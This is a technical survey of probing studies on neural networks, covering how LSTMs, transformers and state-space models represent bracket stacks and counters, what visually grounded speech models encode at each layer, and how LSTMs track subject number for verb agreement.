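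Sennhauser and Berwick also tested which past brackets the network retains. Once a pair of brackets has closed, its type no longer affects any prediction. After { [ { } ] [, for example, only the first and last characters still matter. They trained a second LSTM, the decoder, to write out the preceding characters, newest first, from the frozen state of a network with 20 hidden units. When the fourth-to-last character still mattered, the decoder got its type wrong less than 1.8% of the time. When it no longer mattered, the error rate was 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. About ten characters back, the decoder could not recover irrelevant brackets at all.

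The 1.8% is unsurprising because an LSTM has access to earlier brackets only through its state, so a network that closes nearly all brackets correctly must store the types of the open ones there. The 33% is more interesting because nothing in the task required discarding closed brackets. A network that stored only its last few inputs would recover open and closed brackets equally well. A stack removes a bracket when it closes, and the LSTM's behaviour is close to that, although some information about closed brackets remains for a few steps.

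Despite this result, Sennhauser and Berwick concluded that LSTMs do not learn the rules of the language. They trained networks with 10 hidden units on only half of the possible distances between matching brackets, and the error on the other distances was 5.4 times higher. When they instead left out every second nesting depth, the error was 5.9 times higher. Networks that had seen only short distances or shallow nesting did even worse on the rest. They argue that a network that had learned the rules would generalise, so these networks must use a statistical approximation.

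This is good evidence that these networks had not learned a general procedure. But it is weaker evidence about LSTMs in general, because a string of 100 characters can have 50 brackets open at once, and a network with 10 units has little room to store them.

### Why a limit on depth matters

Bhattamishra and colleagues later trained LSTMs to predict which symbols could come next in Dyck-2 strings, using the same string lengths and strict scoring as Suzgun and colleagues. On new strings of 2 to 50 symbols, the LSTMs were 99.5% accurate, compared with the median of 31% in the earlier study.

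Bhattamishra and colleagues think the difference comes from tuning. They tried about 56 settings, with up to 256 hidden units and 100 passes through the data, and averaged the five best, which measures the best that training can achieve. Suzgun and colleagues reported the median of ten runs with four hidden units, which measures what one small network typically achieves. But Bhattamishra and colleagues also got good results with networks as small as eight units, so size alone doesn't explain the earlier failure.

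On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, accuracy fell to 75.1%. Longer strings also tend to be more deeply nested, so Bhattamishra and colleagues repeated the experiment with at most 10 brackets open at once, in both training and testing. Accuracy was then 99.6% on strings of 52 to 100 symbols and 96.0% on strings of 102 to 150 symbols. For Dyck-4, the depth limit raised accuracy on strings of 52 to 100 symbols from 50.7% to 95.1%. Most of the errors on long strings therefore came from depth rather than length.

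A counter needs much less memory than a stack. Counting to $N$ takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, but storing $N$ open brackets of two types takes $N$ bits. With 24 bits, a network could count to more than 16 million or store 24 open brackets. An LSTM can therefore keep count through strings far longer than any in these tests, but a stack needs another bit for each additional level of nesting.

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, made this precise for Dyck-(k, m). Suppose that a network has $d$ hidden units and that each unit stores $p$ bits. It then has at most $2^{dp}$ different states. There are $k^m$ ways to have $m$ brackets open, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets, so the network needs a different state for each. Therefore

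$$2^{dp} \geq k^m \quad\text{and so}\quad d \geq \frac{m \log_2 k}{p}$$

This bound applies to every recurrent network, no matter how complicated its update is. It also means no network with finite precision can handle Dyck-2 at unlimited depth.

Hewitt and colleagues constructed an LSTM with $3m\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - m$ hidden units, which is within a constant factor of the bound. For 100,000 types of bracket and a depth of 3, this is 150 units. An earlier general method, which uses about one unit for every possible stack, would need $10^{20}$. Sennhauser and Berwick's experiments used strings of 100 characters with two types of bracket and up to 50 open at once. The construction needs 100 units for these strings, twice as many as their largest network had.

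They also trained LSTMs of exactly the size given by the formula, with between 2 and 128 types of bracket and a depth of 3 or 5. After training on 20 million tokens, the average error in closing brackets was below 0.0001 in every case, even on strings longer than those in training. With 128 types and depth 5, the network has 100 units and there are about 34 billion ways to fill the stack. The network saw only a tiny fraction of these in training, so it cannot have memorised each one. This counts against Sennhauser and Berwick's conclusion about LSTMs in general, at least when the depth is limited.

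### How the gates can implement a stack

The construction of Hewitt and colleagues also shows what a classifier might find in a network that has a stack. In its simplest version, the cell state has $m$ slots, one for each level of nesting, and each slot has one unit for each type of bracket. The gates do the following:

- At an opening bracket, the candidate proposes the new bracket for every slot, but the input gate is open only for the first empty one. The forget gate is open everywhere, so the other slots keep their contents.
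- At a closing bracket, the forget gate shuts for the most recently filled slot and erases it. The input gate is shut everywhere.
- The output gate lets only the most recently filled slot through to the hidden state.

For the string ( [ ] ( ) ), slot 1 holds a round bracket from step 1 until step 6. Slot 2 holds a square bracket from step 2 until step 3, then a round bracket from step 4 until step 5.

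In this network, the cell values add up to the depth, because each open bracket sets one unit to 1. A linear classifier would therefore decode the depth perfectly, although the network has no counter. The hidden state contains only the newest bracket, so a classifier trained on the hidden state could not find the rest of the stack.

Researchers could also miss a perfect stack if they number the brackets in their target from only one end. In this cell state, a linear classifier can read the second bracket from the bottom, because it is always in slot 2, but it can't reliably read the second bracket from the top. That bracket is in slot 1 when two brackets are open and in slot 2 when three are open, so the classifier's fixed weights would have to be larger for slot 1 in the first case and for slot 2 in the second. Hewitt and colleagues' construction for simple RNNs always keeps the newest bracket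 in the first slot, so numbering from the top works there instead.

Bhattamishra and colleagues looked for both the depth and the stack in trained LSTMs. They used a classifier with one hidden layer of 32 units to predict the depth from the cell state of a network trained on Dyck-2. Its accuracy was 100%, counting a string as correct only if the depth was right at every step. As the slot construction shows, this result is consistent with a stack as well as a counter.

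For the contents of the stack, they trained ten linear classifiers on the hidden state, one for each of the ten levels. Each predicted a round bracket, a square bracket or nothing. The classifiers did well, including on strings of 52 to 150 symbols, when the network had trained only on strings of up to 50. But Bhattamishra and colleagues trained these classifiers together with the LSTM, using the combined loss

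$$L = L_{\text{next symbol}} + \tfrac{1}{20} L_{\text{stack}}$$

The second term changes the LSTM's weights so that a linear classifier can read the stack from its hidden state. The result is evidence that an LSTM can store its stack in this form, but it doesn't show whether the LSTM would do so without the extra term. Testing that requires a frozen network, for the reason given in the first section.

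There is better evidence for what these LSTMs learned by ordinary training. Bhattamishra and colleagues used a trained network to generate every string of up to 10 symbols that it accepted as valid. It produced exactly the 1,619 valid Dyck-2 strings of those lengths, including the empty one. The network therefore follows the rule perfectly at these lengths, which requires storing the types of up to five open brackets in order. Bhattamishra and colleagues still write that the exact mechanism "is not entirely clear".

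Even a perfect readout of the stack would not show whether the network pushes and pops, because it could be counting instead. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) proves that counting is enough for Dyck-(k, m). The method counts opening and closing brackets separately for each type at each level of nesting. In ( [ ] (, for example, level 2 has had one square opening, one square closing and one round opening, so the bracket still open there is round. Subtracting closings from openings in this way gives the contents of every stack slot, so when the depth is limited, $k \times m$ counters store the same information as a stack. Only the way the network updates that information can distinguish the two.

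### Transformers and state-space models

Recent work has mostly used transformers. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained one-layer transformers on Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6 in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*. For each bracket type, they then trained classifiers, from linear ones to six-layer networks, to predict the depth after every token. Even the linear classifiers had high accuracy. Accuracy was near chance on a control task with random depths, so the classifiers were not just memorising the data.

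They also wrote a program for Dyck-1, compiled it into a transformer's weights instead of training one, and checked that their classifiers could find the depth there. This check is useful because a failure would have shown that the classifiers miss depth even when it is present, but it is rare in this literature. Hao's hand-built LSTMs could serve the same purpose for recurrent networks. When Hao used them to test five methods that highlight the important inputs, all five gave misleading results.

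Tiwari and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish stacks from counters, although the paper's title refers to stacks. In these languages each stack contains only one type of bracket, so its depth is the only information it holds. Accuracy was higher for Shuffle-6 than for Dyck-1, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to each of the six depths changing less often. Another possible reason is that each depth is usually smaller when six types share a string, so there are fewer values to tell apart.

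Depth decoding also means something different in a transformer. An LSTM has to carry the depth forward because it can't look back at earlier tokens. A transformer can look at all of them at every step, so it can recompute the depth each time instead of storing it. Tiwari and colleagues state that they make no causal claim. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) takes up the causal question for Dyck-1 and for shuffles of up to eight types, where counters are again enough.

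*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses a language that requires tracking bracket types. It trains two-layer transformers on Dyck-(20, 10), where they close 98.2 to 100% of brackets correctly when the opening bracket is at least 10 positions back. The paper can test separately for the type of the newest open bracket, which a stack would supply, and the depth, which a counter would supply. As its title indicates, a network does not always use a variable that a classifier can decode from it.

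Like the networks in this report, state-space models carry a state from step to step, but they update it with a linear rule that computers can process quickly. The best-known one is Mamba. *Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs* (2025) analyses what such models can compute, and notes that the ability to count is enough to recognise bounded Dyck languages.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) compares classifier scores across the layers of LSTMs and Mamba models trained on Dyck-2, with four runs of each. The LSTM's average score rose from 0.73 at the lowest of four layers to 0.998 at the next, and Mamba's rose from 0.81 to 0.999. This suggests that, in both models, the lowest layer only partly computes the structure and later layers complete it. In a transformer, the information was available almost immediately. On strings of length 120, however, Mamba outperformed the transformer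 by about 15 percentage points, and the gap was nearly the same for two, three and four types of bracket.

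## Reading phonemes, words and meaning from networks trained on speech and images

Researchers can work out the correct depth or stack after every token in a bracket language. Spoken language has no such exact rules, but linguists describe it at several levels, from single sounds through words to the meaning of a whole sentence. Researchers have used diagnostic classifiers to find out which of these levels a recurrent network represents, and in which layers.

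### Matching captions to photographs

The networks in these studies are visually grounded speech models. They learn from photographs and spoken captions, without transcripts and without any sign of where one word ends and the next begins. A recurrent network, the utterance encoder, turns each caption into a vector, and an image encoder turns each photograph into a vector of the same size. Training brings the vectors of a matching pair closer together than those of mismatched pairs. Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi (2017), in *Representations of language in a model of visually grounded speech signal*, used this loss:

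$$L = \sum_{(c,p)} \Big( \sum_{p' \neq p} \big[m + D(c,p) - D(c,p')\big]_+ + \sum_{c' \neq c} \big[m + D(c,p) - D(c',p)\big]_+ \Big)$$

Here $D(c,p)$ is the distance between caption $c$ and its photograph $p$, $c'$ and $p'$ are captions and photographs from other pairs, and $m$ is a margin. $[x]_+$ equals $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If the margin is 0.2 and the right photograph is at a distance of 0.3, a wrong photograph at 0.4 adds 0.1 to the loss, and a wrong one at 0.6 adds nothing.

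A photograph of a man on a bicycle matches both "a man rides a bike" and "a guy is cycling", which sound quite different. The network must use the sounds to recognise the words, but its final vector should depend only on the meaning. This suggests the hypothesis that lower layers represent the form of speech (its sounds and word forms), while higher layers represent meaning and discard form. If so, classifiers should predict form less accurately and meaning more accurately at each higher layer. This hypothesis is looser than the ones about arithmetic, which specified a value for every token, so results can agree with it more easily.

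### Phonemes instead of sound

Gelderloos and Chrupała tested the hypothesis on a simplified task in 2016. Their network read phonemes instead of audio. Phonemes are the smallest units of sound that can distinguish two words, such as the last sounds of "pad" and "pat". The researchers used a speech synthesis program to transcribe the written captions of MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with at least five captions each, and then removed the word boundaries. The network had three GRU layers of 1,024 units, each of which read the hidden states of the one below. It used the last hidden state of the top layer to predict a vector of image features that an image recognition network had computed for the photograph.

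The network ranked the right photograph among the top five of 5,000 for 18.0% of captions, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A GRU that read whole words reached 20.5%, and a model that added word vectors reached 15.8%.

Classifiers found word boundaries less accurately from higher layers of the network, with scores falling from 0.88 to 0.82. Gelderloos and Chrupała also trained classifiers directly on the phonemes, without the network. These scored 0.80 with the current phoneme alone, 0.87 with the last two and 0.95 with the last four. The classifier on the top layer therefore did little better than one given only the current phoneme. The input contained much more information about word boundaries than the network kept.

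They also took 3,000 pairs of English words that people had rated for similarity of meaning, fed each word to the network and compared the resulting vectors. Here are the correlations for each layer and a measure of how far back its memory reaches.

| Layer | With human ratings of meaning | Same, frequent words only | With difference in sound | Average position of shared phonemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
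| 1 (bottom) | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.30 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.33 | −0.24 | 14.9 |
| 3 (top) | 0.28 | 0.45 | −0.15 | 16.8 |

The difference in sound between two words is the number of phonemes that must change to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer word. A more negative correlation means words that sound alike have more similar vectors.

The human ratings have a correlation of −0.08 with difference in sound, because words with related meanings sometimes sound alike. The bottom layer's 0.09 is therefore about what a network that encoded only sounds might reach. The top layer's 0.28 is clearly higher, though well below the 0.48 of the GRU that read whole words. The top layer still encoded form, however, since its vectors correlated more strongly with differences in sound than the human ratings did.

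The last column comes from a different test. For each caption, the researchers found the caption with the most similar vector and noted how far from the end their shared phonemes were. For "A metallic bench on a path in the park", the nearest caption at the bottom layer was "A man riding a bicycle on a path in a park", which has almost the same ending. At the top layer it was "A stone park bench sitting in an empty green park". The layers therefore differ in how far back their memory extends, as well as in how they encode form and meaning. A layer with a longer memory will tend to score better on the meaning of whole captions.

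### From audio to words and sentences

The 2017 network of Chrupała and colleagues received audio. Its input was a short vector of spectral features, called MFCCs, for every 10 milliseconds of sound. A convolutional layer combined six neighbouring vectors at a time and moved forward two or three vectors per step. The recurrent layers above it were recurrent highway layers, which are similar to GRUs but update the state several times between one input and the next. With $s^{(l)}$ as the state after update $l$, each update is

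$$s^{(l)} = h^{(l)} \odot t^{(l)} + s^{(l-1)} \odot (1 - t^{(l)})$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is a tanh candidate and $t^{(l)}$ is a gate, both computed from $s^{(l-1)}$. The first update also uses the new input. These networks made two updates per step. An attention layer then computed a weighted average of the top layer's states over the whole caption, with weights that it learned. This average, scaled to length 1, was the caption's final vector, or utterance embedding.

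They trained one network on Flickr8K, which has 40,000 captions read aloud by 183 people, and another on MS COCO captions spoken by a speech synthesiser. In the survey *Visually grounded models of spoken language*, Chrupała (2021) puts the synthetic set at about 617,000 captions in a single voice. The network trained on synthetic speech ranked the right photograph in the top ten for 44.4% of captions, compared with 56.5% for a network that read the text. On Flickr8K, the speech network scored 25.3% and the text network 49.4%.

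Chrupała and colleagues then averaged each layer's activations over the caption, scaled the result to length 1 and trained several kinds of classifier on it:

- **Utterance length.** A linear regression predicted length best from layer 2 on synthetic speech and from layers 3 and 4 on human speech. The utterance embedding gave worse predictions.
- **Word presence.** A classifier with one hidden layer received the caption's vector and the sound of a word, and predicted whether the caption contained that word. Guessing would score 0.5. The best scores were 0.79 on synthetic speech, from layer 4 of five, and 0.65 on human speech, from layer 3 of four.
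- **Sentence similarity.** The similarity between two captions' vectors increasingly matched human ratings up to layer 4, then matched them less well at layer 5. Räsänen (2026), in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, gives the correlations as above 0.6.
- **Homonyms.** A classifier had to tell which of two words with the same pronunciation a caption contained, for 34 pairs. Overall, this became easier in higher layers. It worked very well for "sale" and "sail", but not at all for "great" and "grate".

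Scaling the vectors to length 1 prevents a classifier from inferring sentence length from vector size, which Adi and colleagues had found was possible with averaged word vectors. The number of time steps in the recording predicted utterance length better than any layer on synthetic speech, but some layers predicted it better on human speech. People speak at different speeds, so those layers must represent something besides duration.

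The word test doesn't separate form from meaning. The absent word for each caption came from another caption, so a classifier could learn that a caption about a beach is more likely to contain "surfboard" than "oven", without detecting the word itself. The two words in the homonym test sound identical, so the classifier can distinguish them only by the rest of the caption. It does better on higher layers, which is evidence that those layers combine more context, but this may or may not involve the meaning of the words.

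The drop at layer 5 in the sentence test looks like evidence against the hypothesis. Chrupała and colleagues suspected that it occurred because the top layer had specialised in the style of MS COCO captions, while the rated sentences came from other collections. On sentences from MS COCO, agreement with the network that read text rose through all five layers. This is weaker support, however, because the check replaced the human ratings with another network trained on the same photographs.

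### Four tests of where the sounds go

Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017), in *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, examined the network trained on synthetic speech more closely, starting with phoneme decoding. They used speech recognition software to find where each phoneme began and ended, averaged the activations over that stretch, and trained a logistic regression to identify the phoneme from the average. They trained it on two thirds of 5,000 captions and tested it on the rest. Always choosing the most common phoneme would be wrong 89% of the time. The classifier made fewer errors than that on the raw MFCCs, and far fewer on the recurrent layers. Errors were lowest on layers 1 and 2 and rose in later layers, though layer 5 still contained a good deal of phoneme information.

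The second experiment used an ABX test instead of a classifier. The researchers synthesised syllables and formed 34,288 triples, such as "be", "me" and "my". "My" shares a consonant with "me" but no phonemes with "be", so the network is correct if its vector for "my" is closer to "me" than to "be". Guessing would score 0.5.

| Representation | ABX accuracy |
|---|---|
| MFCC input | 0.72 |
| Convolutional layer | 0.73 |
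| Recurrent layer 1 | 0.83 |
| Recurrent layer 2 | 0.84 |
| Recurrent layer 3 | 0.80 |
| Recurrent layer 4 | 0.77 |
| Recurrent layer 5 | 0.75 |
| Utterance embedding | 0.67 |

The pattern matches phoneme decoding, so the choice of classifier is less likely to have produced it. When the two competing phonemes belonged to the same class, vowels were the easiest to tell apart, but accuracy on vowels also dropped the most in higher layers. The embedding did worse than the raw input, though this comparison calls for caution because the network had trained on full captions and single syllables were unusual input.

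In the third experiment, Alishahi and colleagues clustered the phonemes by their average activations and compared the clusters with the classes linguists use, such as vowels, nasals and fricatives. The clusters matched these classes much better in the first recurrent layer than in the convolutional layer. The clusters mixed some vowels with /b/ and /g/, consonants that speakers produce with lip or tongue positions similar to those of the vowels.

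The fourth experiment tested whether the network encodes a word's form as well as its meaning. For 25 pairs of synonyms, the researchers took captions containing one word, replaced it with the other and synthesised speech for both versions. They then trained a logistic regression to predict which word a caption contained. Unlike in the word-presence test, both words occur in the same sentences, so the classifier can't use the caption's topic. The error rate was low for all five recurrent layers and relatively high for the utterance embedding.

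This result supports only part of the original hypothesis. The recurrent layers gain information about meaning while keeping much of the form, and most of the loss of form happens in the attention layer. Alishahi and colleagues were surprised that so much phonological information reached the top recurrent layer. The architecture may partly explain this, because each recurrent layer adds its output to its input and passes on the sum. The bottom layer's output therefore remains in the top layer's activations unless later layers cancel it.

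### The same classifiers on random networks

None of these studies included an untrained baseline. *Symbolic inductive bias for visually grounded learning of spoken language* (Chrupała, 2018) reported one for phoneme decoding, using a GRU version of the model trained on human speech. Accuracy was 28.4% from the MFCCs, 48.6% from the untrained network and 52.8% from the trained one. The untrained network therefore achieved about 83% of the trained network's improvement over the MFCCs.

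In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) then studied the problem systematically in three networks: a grounded speech model with four bidirectional GRU layers, a speech recogniser with a very similar recurrent architecture, and a transformer speech recogniser. They compared each trained network with a copy with random weights, using a diagnostic classifier and representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA measures how similar pairs of inputs are in the network's activations and in a reference description, such as their phoneme strings, and computes the correlation between the two sets of similarities.

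They applied both methods at two scopes. At the local scope, the classifier predicted the phoneme at a single time step. At the global scope, they pooled the activations over the whole utterance, and the classifier predicted which phonemes occurred in it. The table gives their results for the grounded speech model.

| Method | Single time step | Whole utterance |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic classifier | Trained and random networks score similarly | Trained network clearly better from the first recurrent layer |
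| RSA | Low correlations for both networks | Trained network clearly better from the first recurrent layer |

Chrupała and colleagues attribute the random networks' good scores to their recurrent state, which keeps traces of neighbouring sounds even without training. These traces help a linear classifier because the sound of a phoneme depends on the phonemes around it. Phonemes became easier to decode with depth because each further random layer mixes the features again. Random transformers lack this recurrence, and their scores stayed flat across layers. Pooling removes the advantage of random recurrent networks because their activations average out to roughly zero over an utterance.

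A high pooled score could also arise because captions for similar photographs often share words, so a network that represented only what was in the photograph would still show some correlation with phoneme strings. Chrupała and colleagues therefore calculated how much the activations added to a prediction that already used the similarity between the photographs. Activations in the upper recurrent layers still added substantially.

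### Which earlier conclusions hold up

Phonemes are much easier to decode from recurrent layers than from the input, as the 2017 study found. This is weak evidence of learning, because the random network in Chrupała's 2018 comparison showed most of the same improvement.

The decline above layer 2 is more convincing. Phonemes become easier to decode with depth in random recurrent networks, so training probably caused the decline. However, the network of Alishahi and colleagues had a different kind of recurrent layer from the random networks in the 2020 comparison.

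The location of the peak differed between models. In the 2020 grounded model, most measures peaked at layers 3 and 4 of four, whereas the 2017 network peaked at layers 1 and 2 of five. Chrupała's survey notes that studies have been inconsistent about which layers encode phonemes best. The claim that lower layers represent form may therefore hold only for some architectures and training sets.

On the whole, the findings about meaning are more likely to come from training. A random network hasn't been trained on images, so it can't represent the relation between two words that sound different. The rise from 0.09 to 0.28 in the phoneme network must therefore come from training, even without a random copy for comparison. The sentence ratings are less clear. Captions with similar meanings often share words and therefore sounds, so a random network might reach a fair correlation on them. The homonym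 results are also less clear, since some of the improvement with depth could come from random mixing of the context.

In the synonym test, low error on the recurrent layers does not require learning, because the two words already sound different. The high error on the embedding is the informative result, and the right comparison for it would be a random network with the same attention layer.

The survey also describes how later work similarly weakened a claim about segmentation. Harwath and Glass found in 2019 that activation peaks in a grounded model line up with phoneme boundaries. Khorrami and Räsänen later found lower scores, and much of the same segmentation in untrained networks.

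### Alignment, pooling and data splits

Text comes in separate tokens, but speech is continuous, so researchers have to make several choices before they can train a classifier on it.

Researchers first have to decide which time steps belong to which phoneme. Alishahi and colleagues used forced alignment, in which a speech recogniser matches a known transcription to the audio, and removed the few captions on which it failed. Their network took one step for every 30 milliseconds, so a phoneme lasting 60 milliseconds covers only about two steps, and a small alignment error can mislabel half of them. A recurrent network may also represent a sound most clearly slightly after it occurs. Researchers can check for both problems by shifting all the labels a step or two and retraining the classifier. If accuracy rises, the original labels were in the wrong place.

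Pooling also affects the results. Averaging over a phoneme discards changes within it, which may be why the MFCCs did so poorly in the phoneme-decoding test. Averaging over an utterance discards the order of the sounds. Chrupała and colleagues also tried pooling with learned weights, but the results were more erratic than with a plain average. A conclusion that changes with the scope is the clearest sign of a bad choice. From single time steps alone, they would have concluded that training only weakly affects how recurrent networks encode phonemes. They recommend using both scopes and always testing a random network.

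The division into training and test data matters for a similar reason. Chrupała and colleagues split their data by utterance in 2017, as did Alishahi and colleagues, so the same words appear in both sets. Since a hidden state contains traces of earlier sounds, a phoneme classifier can learn to recognise a frequent word such as "man" and predict its vowel from the consonant before it. If it does, accuracy will fall on words that are absent from the training data. Similarly, each photograph has several captions, and if captions of the same photograph appear in both sets, a classifier for meaning can succeed by recognising the scene. Gelderloos and Chrupała avoided this by splitting their data by photograph.

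Chrupała could identify the speaker with 29.7% accuracy from the utterance embeddings of a grounded model trained on human speech. When he also trained the model to match speech to written text, accuracy fell to 10.1%, so the first model's embeddings contained voice information that the task did not need. A classifier trained and tested on the same speakers can use such information, and its accuracy will then fall on new speakers. The synthetic captions have only one voice, so results on them are not evidence that a network recognises phonemes regardless of who is speaking.

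*From Sound to Sense* (2026), which trains models to find objects in satellite and aerial images from spoken descriptions, balances voices and noise in the data for its classifiers so that they cannot rely on artefacts of the speech synthesiser. The baseline also has to match the data, so when labels are unevenly distributed, the paper calculates chance from how often each label occurs instead of assuming all labels are equally common.

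### Grounded speech models today

Later work on recurrent and convolutional grounded models mostly agrees with the ordering found in 2017. Räsänen reviews experiments in which he and Khorrami trained both kinds of model on synthetic and real speech. Phonemes were most prominent in the early layers, syllables in the middle and words in the deeper layers, and the results also held for recordings of people speaking to infants. A later study found the same order during training, with phonemes first, then words, then links between words and things in the images. The order held whether training emphasised audio alone or audio with images.

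Most current speech models are transformers that first learn from audio alone, by predicting hidden stretches of it. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) summarises the usual pattern, in which the low layers represent acoustic and speaker information, the middle layers represent phonemes and words, and the top layers return towards the training task. The top layers therefore do not necessarily represent the most abstract information. The paper also tracks one model during training and finds that the acoustic information in the low layers appears within a few thousand updates, while the peak for phonemes develops late.

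A word classifier might only be recognising short strings of phonemes. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) tests this by removing phoneme information from the activations of two speech models, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, before training the word classifier. After the removal, a linear classifier identified phonemes much less accurately, though still better than chance. Word classification accuracy still peaked at a little over 90%, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. The models therefore encode words partly independently of their local sounds. Both models learned without images, so images aren't necessary for representing words.

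*The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots, 2025) is the most direct recent test of what images add. It compares wav2vec 2.0 with FaST-VGS+, which starts from the same weights and continues training on spoken captions and photographs. Wav2vec 2.0 is a stricter baseline than a random network for measuring the effect of images, because both models already encode a lot about speech.

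After training with images, the vectors for two recordings of the same word were much more similar. The vectors for synonyms did not become more similar, and in later layers they became slightly less similar. To look for weaker traces of meaning, Sauter and colleagues took 117 words from nine groups, such as vegetables, emotions and financial terms, all recorded by one speaker. They fitted a linear projection that separated the groups as well as possible, then calculated a silhouette score, which is high when words are closer to their own group than to other groups. They did the same for the text model BERT and a version of BERT trained with images. Here are the scores for each model's best layer.

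| Model | Input | Trained with images | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | Speech | No | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| FaST-VGS+ | Speech | Yes | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| BERT | Text | No | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Visually grounded BERT | Text | Yes | 0.62 | 0.42 |

Images improved the grouping by meaning in the text model and made it much worse in the speech model. The projection had 768 inputs and few words to learn from, so it may create some of the grouping itself. A control with shuffled labels would measure how much. This effect would be present in both speech models, though, so it is unlikely to explain the large gap between them.

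This is evidence against the assumption that learning from images reliably adds meaning to a speech model. It is weaker evidence against the 2017 findings, because FaST-VGS+ was still trained to predict audio, which rewards keeping acoustic detail, while the recurrent networks were trained only to match captions to photographs. The words were also presented one at a time, without the captions that gave the recurrent networks context.

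The kind of image also matters. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) finds that, of the models it compares, AV-HuBERT, which is trained on speech and video of the speaker's lips, correlates least with meaning and syntax, although its final layers are among the best for other word and sound properties. The paper suggests that lip movements help the model fill in missing audio directly, so the model has less need to learn what the words mean.

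## Following subject number through a sentence

Subject number is a much narrower target than the sounds and meanings that researchers looked for in speech models. An English verb in the present tense has to match its subject in number, so we say "the key is on the table" but "the keys are on the table". If other words separate the subject from the verb, a network that reads from left to right has to keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural, and researchers can look for this information at every word in between.

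### Why agreement is a test of structure

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used subject-verb agreement to test LSTMs. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. A noun like "cabinet", which comes between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject, is called an attractor. People sometimes mistakenly make the verb agree with an attractor.

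Most sentences have no attractor, and a network can handle them with a crude rule such as "agree with the most recent noun". When the most recent noun is an attractor, this rule is always wrong. A rule that looks back a fixed number of words also fails, because any number of words can come between subject and verb. Even a complete list of the nouns isn't enough. After "The toys of the boy" the next verb must be plural, but after "The toys that the boy" it must be singular, as in "the toys that the boy likes". The nouns are the same, but the choice of "of" or "that" determines which one the verb agrees with.

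Passing the test still does not prove that a network represents sentence structure. A network that stored only the number of the first noun would get "The keys to the cabinet are" right. It would fail when another noun comes before the subject, or when the next verb belongs to a later subject, as "likes" does.

### What the behavioural tests found

Linzen and colleagues first trained an LSTM with 50 hidden units directly to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural, given a Wikipedia sentence up to that verb. It was wrong on only 0.83% of the test sentences, which is less impressive given that an LSTM that saw only the common nouns was wrong on just 4.2%. The gap was much larger on sentences with several attractors. With four of them before the verb, the full network was wrong on 17.6% of sentences, and the networks that saw only nouns were wrong on up to 84%.

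Language models did much worse. They get no direct training on agreement, so Linzen and colleagues checked whether the model gave the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. Their own small model chose the wrong form 6.78% of the time overall and did worse than guessing on the hardest sentences. A far larger model from Google, with about a billion parameters, was wrong on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that training a model to predict the next word is not enough for it to learn agreement.

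Less than two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained LSTM language models, searching carefully over model sizes and training settings, and their model did nearly as well on Linzen's test sentences as the network trained directly on agreement. They couldn't say which difference in training was responsible for the improvement, but the next-word objective itself clearly hadn't caused the earlier failure.

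They also wanted to rule out cues from meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. So they replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". In Italian, their LSTMs chose the right form in 92.1% of the real sentences and 85.5% of the nonsense ones, compared with 94.5% and 88.4% for people.

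The English scores were lower, at 81.0% and 74.1%, and came from only 41 real sentences and nine nonsense versions of each. These sentences cover two constructions, one of which tests agreement between two verbs ("presents ... and states") instead of between a subject and a verb. In that construction the networks did better on nonsense (82.5%) than on real sentences (67.5%), apparently because some real ones are ambiguous, such as "if you have any questions or need".

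### Reading number from ten places in the network

These tests show that the network usually encodes the subject's number when it predicts the verb, but not where it stores this information or how the information gets lost. To find out, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, applied diagnostic classifiers to Gulordava's published English model, an LSTM with two layers of 650 units.

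Giulianelli and colleagues first repeated the English test and got 78.1% and 70.7%. They could not explain why these scores were a few points below the published ones. The difference is probably because the published scores are averages over the five best networks, while they ran only one. The test also has only 41 sentences, so each sentence changes the score by 2.4 points.

For the classifiers, they took 1,000 sentences from Linzen's Wikipedia corpus with exactly five words between subject and verb. They ran the network on these sentences and saved ten vectors after every word: the hidden state, the cell state and the three gates, in each of the two layers. They labeled every vector with the number of the sentence's main verb (singular or plural) and trained a separate classifier for each of the ten components. If the subject is "keys", the vectors for "to", "the" and "cabinet" are all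 labeled plural.

They then tested the classifiers separately on sentences where the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one and on sentences where it did the opposite. The table shows the average accuracies over all words for test sentences with five to seven words between subject and verb.

| Layer and outcome | Hidden state | Cell state | Forget gate | Input gate | Output gate |
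|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, network right | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Lower, network wrong | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Upper, network right | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Upper, network wrong | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

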